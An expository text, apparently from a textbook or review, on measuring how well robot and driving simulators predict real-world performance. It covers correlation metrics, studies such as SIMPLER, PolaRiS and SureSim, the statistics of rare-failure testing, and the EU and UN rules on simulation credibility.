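In the GAUGE tests, every engine got some motions badly wrong. Such an engine may still be good enough for choosing between two policies if the one that scores higher in simulation also does better on the real robot. To check this, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on hardware and compare the scores.

### Three measures of agreement

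Let Rᵢ be the real score of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated score, and N the number of policies. The *Pearson correlation* r measures how close the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear relationship. When applied to simulated and real scores, it is also called the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. The *Spearman correlation* ρ, which appeared earlier in the comparison of language models, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

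*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if policies i and j rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance among the misordered pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 0 when simulation puts every pair in the correct order.

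| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

In this example, the real scores differ from their mean by +0.23, +0.03 and −0.27, and the simulated ones by +0.07, +0.17 and −0.23, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.80. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in reality and 2, 1, 3 in simulation, so the Spearman correlation is 0.5. The simulator misorders only A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13. A team that relied on the simulator would choose B, whose real score is 0.2 lower than A's.

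### High correlation with the wrong level

All three measures can be perfect even when the simulated scores are far from the real ones. Suppose another simulator gives the same policies 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0, but policy C fails 30% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time in reality. This simulator can be used to choose the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to deploy.

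Measuring errors in level requires a separate number. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, a study of surgical robots, use the mean bias error:

$$\text{MBE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i - R_i)$$

The average difference here is +0.27. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so it also helps to average the absolute differences, which are the performance gaps of the individual policies.

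Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. Suppose three policies have real scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 and simulated scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The simulator ranks them in reverse order, so the Pearson correlation (r) is −1. Adding a fourth policy that always fails, both in simulation and in reality, raises r to 0.97, although the simulator still reverses the order of the three good ones. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2, which makes the ranking errors easier to detect.

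MMRV has the opposite weakness. If three policies score 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 in reality, a simulator that reverses their order has an MMRV of only 0.017, because MMRV weights each ranking error by the difference in real scores. A low value may therefore mean only that the policies were about equally good.

### From navigation to scanned rooms

In 2020, Kadian and colleagues studied whether simulated scores predict real performance for robots that navigate indoors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) credits their work with showing that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in reality. Researchers therefore have to check even a realistic-looking simulator against paired measurements from simulation and the real world.

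SIMPLER, a 2024 system by Li, Hsu and colleagues, extended the approach to robot arms and introduced MMRV. It tests policies trained on real data, so the simulator has to look and respond like the real setup. To achieve this, SIMPLER fits the simulated arm's control to real motion and pastes real photographs behind the simulated objects. Its rankings matched the real ones well for the policies of the time. But a pasted photograph works only for a fixed camera, and most newer general-purpose policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist.

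Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, replaced the photograph with a three-dimensional scan:

1. A person films the room for two to five minutes and films the robot separately.
2. A program converts the videos into *Gaussian splats*, small colored disks in space that it can draw from any viewpoint. It also extracts a solid surface for collisions.
3. It attaches the robot's disks to the matching parts of the simulated arm, so that they move with the joints.
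4. A generative model creates 3D objects from photographs, and the user places them in the scene.

PolaRiS reconstructs a real scene, typically in under 30 minutes on one consumer GPU, and uses Isaac Sim to compute the physics. It also fine-tunes each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations to accustom it to simulated images, not to teach it new skills. These demonstrations don't have to come from the scene or task in the test. Jain and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores across several real scenes, and 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots in many places.

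*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated the process further. The system builds a scene from a single video, including drawers and doors that open, and a vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the mean Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. The scores agreed this well even though the masses and frictions were only estimates, which suggests that precise values matter little for ranking policies on such tasks.

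SimFoundry's correlation was more than 0.59 higher than PolaRiS's, which implies that PolaRiS's was below about 0.32. That is far below the 0.9 that Jain and colleagues report, but the comparison left out simulator-specific fine-tuning, which is part of the PolaRiS method. The result shows that SimFoundry works better than PolaRiS without that step, but it doesn't show that PolaRiS works badly when used as intended.

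#### Comparing training methods

The policies tested in the simulator and on the robot can also be different networks. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compare four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. For each method and task, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and another with real ones, then tested the first in simulation and the second on a real robot. Across 16 combinations of method and task, the simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06.

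Combining tasks in this way can make a simulator look better at comparing methods than it is. Suppose method X beats method Y in reality by 0.9 to 0.8 on an easy task and by 0.2 to 0.1 on a hard one, but their scores are swapped in simulation on both tasks. The Pearson correlation over the four points is still 0.96, because both methods also score much lower on the hard task in simulation. The tasks in *H2RBench* differ greatly in difficulty. In simulation, the four methods succeeded 57–82% of the time at placing a mug on a plate but only 2–35% of the time at putting a ring on a peg. A separate correlation for each task would be more informative, although each would rest on only four points.

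### Three simulators and the same five policies

Correlations from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own policies and tasks. *A Practical Recipe* avoids this by testing the same five policies in three simulators and on a real arm. The policies were the VLAs π₀, π₀-FAST, π₀.₅, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. They were tested on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening containers, although SIMPLER lacked two of these. The study used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

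The researchers changed one aspect of the tasks at a time: the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself. They ran 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts of each policy for every combination of task and type of change. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings for each type of change, followed by averages of all three measures.

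| Simulator and engine | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena (MuJoCo) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (SAPIEN) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| REALM (Isaac Sim) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

REALM, a 2025 benchmark with realistic images and carefully matched robot control, had the best average on every measure. Without the new-object test, which SIMPLER doesn't have, the average Spearman correlations are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70, and the simulators rank in the same order. The simulators use different engines, images and objects, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the differences in their results.

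The researchers checked whether mismatched objects were responsible using the task with the worst match across simulators, putting a banana in a box. They replaced the banana in REALM with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. Success rates changed, but the policies' ranking didn't. They conclude that the simulator's overall fidelity matters more than the exact object. This is reasonable evidence for similar long objects in one task, but it doesn't cover objects that require a different grip.

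The published rankings also allow two comparisons with methods that use no simulator. In real tests, π₀.₅ was the best policy for three of the four types of change. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked it first for all four, so each identified the best policy three times out of four, as often as someone who always guessed π₀.₅. Using the real ranking under one type of change to predict the real ranking under another gives an average Spearman correlation of 0.65 over the six possible pairs. REALM does only slightly better, at 0.70, but it requires no robot.

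#### Matching the pattern of failures

A simulator can also help developers find a policy's weaknesses, but only if the policy struggles with the same things in both places. To measure this, the researchers rescaled each policy's success rates. If S_d is the success rate under change d, the policy's sensitivity to that change is

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates over all the types of change. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time with a new appearance, 50% with a new layout, 60% with new wording and 30% with a new object has sensitivities of 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The averages over the five policies were:

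| Environment | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

REALM reproduced the real order of difficulty, but a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout changes when new objects were the bigger problem on the robot. However, the measure ignores the size of the drop, so a policy whose success rates range only from 68% to 70% also gets values from 0 to 1.

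The researchers propose that simulators which reproduce the real failure pattern also rank policies better. Their data fit this hypothesis, but three simulators are too few to establish it. They also changed REALM's layout test to move the target objects, whereas the original moved or changed only the surrounding objects, so their results apply to the modified version.

#### Light fine-tuning

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and the Pearson correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, while the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The average error in sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.04.

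Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best results overall. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the failure pattern matched real-world failures less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had memorized the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

Fine-tuning is a way to calibrate the test rather than improve the policy, and some policies got worse at stacking cubes. Because fine-tuning also makes the network in the simulator different from the original, a team should confirm the result on the robot before relying on it. The best number of demonstrations may differ for other tasks, and finding it requires real scores for comparison.

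### How little five policies can establish

Thousands of rollouts make each policy's score more precise, but a correlation over five policies still has only five points. If a simulator ranked five policies at random, its Spearman correlation would be 0.7 or higher 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Swapping two neighboring policies changes the correlation by 0.1. REALM's average covers four rankings, so a high value is less likely to be due to chance, but the rankings are not independent because all four involve the same five policies.

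The uncertainty in a Pearson correlation has a convenient approximate formula. For N policies, the ends of the 95% interval are

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right)$$

For r = 0.79 and five policies, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with both a nearly perfect simulator and a useless one. Showing that the true correlation is above 0.5 would take about 18 policies with the same observed correlation. The formula also assumes that the policies are a random sample from a larger population. These five came from only two model families, so even this wide interval may be too narrow for other kinds of policy.

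The real scores are also noisy. Nine tasks with five rollouts each give 45 real rollouts per policy and type of change, so a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 36% to 64%. Two policies with similar scores could easily swap ranks if the researchers repeated the real test. Even a perfect simulator's rankings would then differ from some of the real ones, so the correlations may understate how well the simulators predict real performance. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators or policies.

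### Learned simulators as test beds

In a learned simulator, the policy receives an image and chooses an action, a video model generates the next images, and the process repeats. This requires no 3D models or friction coefficients. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on DROID, a large collection of recordings from a standard robot-arm setup. Each rollout started from the first image of a real RoboArena test, and the policy then acted in generated video for 30 seconds. The 4,186 rollouts, from eight policies, took about 100 hours on an H100 GPU.

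The simulated scores agreed closely with the real RoboArena scores (Pearson r = 0.989, Spearman ρ = 0.970). With eight policies, the approximate 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is 0.94 to 0.998, so this is much stronger evidence than a similar figure from five policies. The result is also surprising, because Jain and colleagues found in 2025 that openly available video models struggled to model physical interactions reliably.

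The result depends partly on the scoring. A video model has no exact object positions for a success predicate to check, so Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o watch the videos and give each one a score from 0 to 5. Videos sometimes go wrong, for example when an object disappears as the gripper touches it. A rollout that breaks down during the approach gets 1 point, and one that breaks down at first contact gets 3. The policy thus gets credit for what it had achieved before the error. The correlation was lower with another judge or with a simple success rate:

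| Judge | Pearson r, score from 0 to 5 | Pearson r, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

The approximate interval for the success rate with GPT-4o is 0.54 to 0.98. When GPT-4o also used the wrist camera to judge success, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862, because generated wrist images contain more errors. Jeon and colleagues compared these scoring methods on the same eight policies, so the best figure may be slightly too high. A new set of policies would be a good test of it.

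They also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines and disaster sites, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the original RoboArena scores, so the ranking hardly changes with the scenery in the video model. Nobody tested the policies in a real mine, so how they would perform there is unknown.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of policy in a video model and on a real robot, from 20 starting positions per task. The researchers trained a separate model for each task on about 600 recordings of a robot interacting with the objects, which took one person around six hours to collect. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, but in three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the model. The graphs also include half-trained versions of the policies,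 which widen the range of scores. A wider range tends to raise the correlation, as it did in the earlier example with the policy that always failed.

#### Other judges

Zbinden and colleagues scored simulated attempts with a trained classifier instead of a general-purpose model. Their learned simulator generates video of a surgical robot attempting tasks such as picking up a needle or tying a knot, and the classifier, trained on 2,310 labeled clips, labels each attempt as a success or failure. They report good agreement between the classifier and human labelers, and a strong correlation between simulated scores and the real robot's performance on a practice pad. The classifier takes little compute to run, but each new task needs new labeled clips.

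Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, built their scenes in a physics engine, so their judge could use exact positions as well as images. A vision-language model estimates the robot's progress in every frame, and the average over the last 30% of the frames becomes the score. Crowdworkers also watched pairs of videos, without knowing which policy was which, and chose the better one. More than 8,500 such choices went into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ such that

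$$P(\text{policy } i \text{ preferred to policy } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

If one policy has three times the strength of another, people should prefer it 75% of the time. Pairwise choices can capture qualities that a success predicate doesn't measure, such as clumsy movement. But they don't show how well a policy performs in absolute terms, because one policy can win every comparison and still fail most of its tasks.

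### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team that has already chosen a policy needs to know the policy's real success rate, which correlation can't provide. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, estimates this rate by using a few real measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots in a system called SureSim.

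The team samples n + N scenarios and runs the policy in all of them in simulation. It then picks n of them at random and recreates those with the real robot. If fᵢ is the simulated score in scenario i and yᵢ the real one, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \ +\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_i\right)$$

Suppose the simulated score averages 0.72 over all the scenarios. In the paired scenarios, the simulated score averages 0.75 and the real robot's score averages 0.60. The simulated scores are therefore 0.15 too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. This is lower than the real average of 0.60 because the paired scenarios happened to be slightly easier than the rest, judging by their higher simulated average.

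On average, the estimate is right however biased the simulator is, because the fᵢ terms cancel. What the simulator's quality determines is the precision. With a very large number of simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is about Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for the real trials alone. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both have the same spread and their correlation is c, then

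$$\text{Var}(y - f) = 2(1-c)\,\text{Var}(y)$$

so c must be above 0.5. This correlation is across scenarios for one policy, not across policies. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still not help here, if it couldn't predict which objects a particular policy would drop.

#### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. Each trial tried one object in five positions, with partial credit for a grasp. They paired 60 real objects with simulated copies and added 700 other simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulated results reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Since the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, the robot alone would need about 82 objects instead of 60 to match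 this. The 22 extra objects would take about 110 robot runs, which agrees with the reported saving of just over 25%.

They also fine-tuned π₀ to put objects in a box and tested it on random combinations of an object and one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved just over 20% of the real trials. When they left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The fourth position was hard both in simulation and in reality, which accounted for nearly all of the simulator's usefulness. Among the other positions, simulated scores didn't predict where the policy would do better or worse.

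Running more simulations soon stops helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials. In one test with up to 50,000 simulated trials, running more than about 5,000 did not narrow the interval further. A team can estimate the benefit in advance from a small set of pairs by checking whether y − f varies less than y. Building a simulator takes work, so a 20–25% saving is most worthwhile for a team that already has one or will test many policies.

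#### What the guarantee assumes

The confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, not just for large samples, but only under certain conditions:

- All the scenarios come independently from the distribution that the team wants to know about.
- The scenarios for the real trials are a random selection from them.
- The team converts every scenario to simulation in the same way.
- Scores have a known minimum and maximum.

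The experiments fully met only the last of these conditions. The researchers made the paired objects from photographs of about 120 real items, mostly toy food and kitchenware. They took the additional simulated objects from a library of 3D models, after removing types without real counterparts. The real trials were therefore a random selection from the 120 items, not from all the simulated scenarios. If the library objects were easier to grasp and raised the simulated scores by 0.05, the final estimate would be too high by nearly the same amount. The paired trials couldn't reveal this error because they included no library objects. Even if all the conditions hold, the estimate is valid only for the sampled distribution, so a result for toy food doesn't apply to glassware.

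*Beyond Binary Success* reports a much larger benefit from the same method. It tested two policies on a grasping task, using three sets of 20 paired trials for each policy. For π₀.₅, the real trials alone gave estimates from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Correction reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and raised the lowest estimate from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% measured in a larger real test. For π₀, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points.

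Three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and the paired results suggest that luck played a part. Simulation and reality gave different outcomes in 19 of the 60 pairs for π₀.₅ and 15 of 60 for π₀. With that much disagreement, the correction from 20 pairs should vary by 11 to 12 points from set to set, about as much as the real trials alone. SureSim's saving of 20–25% is a more realistic expectation for current simulators.

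## Reasons to trust or distrust simulation in safety decisions

When a simulator helps decide whether a driverless car may carry passengers, a wrong prediction can kill someone, whereas in the robot tests above it usually meant a dropped object. Simulation lets testers record exactly what happened, repeat tests, create dangerous situations without harming anyone, and run far more trials than they could on a road. These are real reasons to rely on it, but each supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

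### Exact records and repeatable tests

A simulator records the exact speeds and distances in a crash, along with the friction under each tire. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct speeds and distances from damage, video and sensor logs. But the simulator's record describes only the simulated world, and the code that judges it can be wrong. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the failed rollouts analyzed from a system called OpenRUA involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A driving test could have the opposite fault and count a drive as safe because there was no collision, even if a cyclist had to swerve out of the way.

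Repeatability helps most when software changes. If an engineer changes the braking code and reruns the same 10,000 scenarios in a reproducible engine, any new failure comes from that change. Aljalbout and colleagues consider this kind of repeatability impossible on real robots. But rerunning a scenario also repeats the simulator's errors, such as those caused by a wrong friction value.

Passing one scenario is also weak evidence that an agent would pass similar ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes test methods that assume *determinacy*, which means that if a car completes a maneuver from one state, it would also complete it from any state along the way. For example, a car that safely overtakes a truck from 100 m behind should also succeed if the test starts partway through the same maneuver. Most of the eight open autopilots in the paper lacked the properties that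 such methods rely on, and it concludes that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible.

That result may not apply to commercial systems, but it weakens any claim that a system that passes a grid of scenarios will also pass the untested ones between them. Random sampling doesn't need this assumption, because it estimates how often failures occur rather than whether any particular untested case is safe.

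### Dangerous situations without harm

A simulator can have a child run out from between parked cars thousands of times, at different speeds and distances. A test track can use a dummy, but every run takes time and equipment.

The weak point is the behavior of simulated people. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent humans as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, while real people act in complex and often irrational ways. If simulated pedestrians always step back when a car approaches, a policy can learn to keep driving toward them, which would be dangerous on a street even though the policy had a perfect record in simulation.

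### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

If every trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. One failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and the team would need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

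Real trials take too long to measure very rare events. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does better would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need 30 years, during which the software would change many times.

Simulation can provide the miles, but the limit applies only to the distribution that the generator samples. Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) brakes fully 30 m from a stopped truck. The sliding-block formula gives a stopping distance of 12.5 m on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), 25 m at μ = 0.4, and 100 m on ice (μ = 0.1). The car hits the truck if μ is below 0.33.

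If an agent fails only on ice, a generator that draws the friction coefficient μ between 0.4 and 0.9 will never produce a failure. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the calculated upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the agent always fails on ice and 1% of real encounters happen there, the true failure rate is 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Running three million trials would lower the limit to 1 in a million and make the discrepancy worse.

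### How often rare conditions occur

A designer who knows about ice can include it deliberately. The overall failure rate is a sum over conditions c:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Simulation is an efficient way to estimate the second factor, the failure rate under a given condition. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the car fails in 10% of those. Such failures then occur in 1 of 100,000 encounters, so random sampling would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who instead runs 1,000 trials with low sun will see about 100 failures and can measure the 10% to within about two percentage points.

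This is probably the best argument for simulated safety tests, but the simulator can't supply the first factor, P(c). If low sun actually blinds the camera in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, however accurate the simulated optics. The sum also omits any condition that nobody thought of.

Recorded driving can replace some of the guesses about how often situations occur. Virginia Tech News' *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that selects test cases from a large database of human driving, covering both everyday situations and rare, dangerous ones. The frequencies are then measured, but they reflect what human drivers encounter. An automated car that brakes more often than people do might create rear-end conflicts that are rare in the database.

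Near misses provide more data than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes a European Commission paper that used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A developer could compare simulated and real near-miss rates long before the cars had enough crashes to compare crash rates.

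### From ordinary agreement to extreme cases

Even if the frequencies are right, the simulator has to be accurate in the rare conditions themselves, where engineers have the least data. For example, a driving simulator might leave out the limit on tire grip. On a wet curve with a radius of 50 m and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a real car can hold the curve up to 15.7 m/s. Below that speed, the simulated and real paths could match in every test. At 20 m/s, the simulated car would still follow the curve, but the real one would slide off the road. The high correlations in the previous section don't address this problem, because they come mostly from everyday tasks with household objects.

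*Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with 53 participants, says the reality gap is partly to blame for faults that appear in the field after extensive simulation. It calls field testing the gold standard. It adds that for robots in space or severe disaster areas, a lack of real data makes it hard even to find out where the simulator is wrong.

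There is also a statistical limit to what real comparisons can establish:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, simulated success})$$

Suppose a team runs 300 random scenarios both in simulation and on the road, and the car succeeds every time in both. The team can be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The road trials alone would have given the same limit, and running more simulations can't lower it. SureSim needed fewer real trials because the scores varied and the simulator predicted part of the variation, but when every trial succeeds, there is no variation to predict.

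The best reply relies on physics instead of statistics. Engineers can measure tire grip on an icy track with nobody nearby and test a camera against low sun in an empty parking lot. They can then combine the validated parts in a simulated scene that would be too dangerous to stage, because tires grip ice the same way whether or not a child is standing ahead. This reasoning is convincing for brakes and tires, which engineers understand well and can test separately. It is much less convincing for a neural network that has to recognize the child, or for what the child does next, because no comparable physical law predicts either.

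### Demonstrations under ideal conditions

In 2010 David Alderson and the control engineer John Doyle described a more general problem, which the safety researcher David Woods later called *Doyle's catch*. Simulation and prototyping tools are now so powerful that a team can demonstrate almost anything if it makes the conditions ideal enough. The braking car above, for example, would pass any demonstration on dry asphalt. Real conditions are rarely ideal, so a system also needs to be robust to everything the demonstration left out.

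This warning applies most strongly when the developer chooses the test conditions. It applies less when an independent tester fixes the parameter ranges and the success predicate in advance and then tries to make the car fail. A car that hits a pedestrian in perfect simulated weather has a serious problem, unless the simulator caused the failure. Le Goues and colleagues also report that faults found in simulation are often unlikely to occur in the field, so a tester should reproduce important failures on a track. Even a hostile tester can use only the conditions that the simulator represents, so simulation is better suited to finding faults and rejecting weak designs than to proving that a design is safe.

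### What EU law requires

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles address these objections in detail. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 lists what a manufacturer must document before using a simulation toolchain (the full set of simulation programs and models) as evidence of safety.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Explain the assumptions and limits of the toolchain and list the scenarios used to validate it |
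| Code | Check for programming and logic errors, and search widely for inputs that cause unrealistic behavior |
| Numerical error | Estimate the errors from time steps, rounding and unfinished iterations, and keep them small enough not to affect validation |
| Sensitivity | Identify the parameters that affect the results most |
| Validation | Choose measures and thresholds, then compare the simulation with real data |
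| Uncertainty | Estimate the uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure, and calculate its effect on the results |
| Records | Store every version used for certification and make random simulations repeatable |

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may run physical tests to check the toolchain.

If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add safety margins. In the braking example, the car needs 12.5 m to stop on dry asphalt. If the friction coefficient could be 10% lower than assumed, it may need 13.9 m. Stopping 1 m short of a pedestrian in simulation would then not be enough to count as safe.

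The credibility rules set no numerical standard for accuracy. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test. This is reasonable, since parking and motorway driving need different levels of accuracy, but it makes the outcome depend on the authority's expertise. The rules also require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. Critics question this kind of extrapolation, from ordinary to extreme cases, and the rules don't explain how to prove that it holds.

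The other parts of the regulation therefore matter as much as the handbook. Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness tests on a track and on roads, choosing those that fit the vehicle's intended conditions. The tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events promptly and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the original assessment. These reports can reveal a condition that the simulation lacked, but only after cars have encountered it in traffic.

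These rules still apply in late 2026. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left the credibility rules unchanged.

### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted international rules for automated driving. The rules will require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). UN Regulation No. 185, the main text for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

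*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes provisions that require manufacturers to explain how they selected scenarios and which metrics and targets they used to decide that the scenarios covered the intended driving conditions. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix interprets this to mean that evidence from one kind of test can fill a gap in another. That is sensible when a track test fills a gap in the simulation. Using simulation to cover a situation with no road or track data is riskier, because nobody has checked the simulator in that situation.

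Assessors may also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the UN rules rely more on safety management, a written safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This fits the arithmetic above, since no practical number of road tests before approval could establish a fatality rate.

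Some details are still unsettled. In October, GlobalAutoRegs listed a British paper on requirements that have no matching assessment provisions, and a Japanese proposal on systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Japan raised concerns about reproducing and explaining the decisions of such systems. The United States is preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on advanced testing methods, and is taking comments until July 2027.

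### Simulated collisions from real drives

Developers also use simulation to complete their road data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which the robotaxi company Waymo published in 2020, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if operators had not taken control, and counted another 29 contacts, so 62% of the 47 events came from simulation.

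These simulations start from real traffic, so Waymo didn't have to guess how often the situations arise. But nobody can check the 29 predictions directly, because the operator's intervention changed what happened next. A developer can check the simulator indirectly by starting a simulation a few seconds before each actual contact, letting the simulated road users react on their own, and seeing whether the contact still occurs. Repeating this with ordinary drives that ended safely would show how often the simulator predicts contacts that don't happen.
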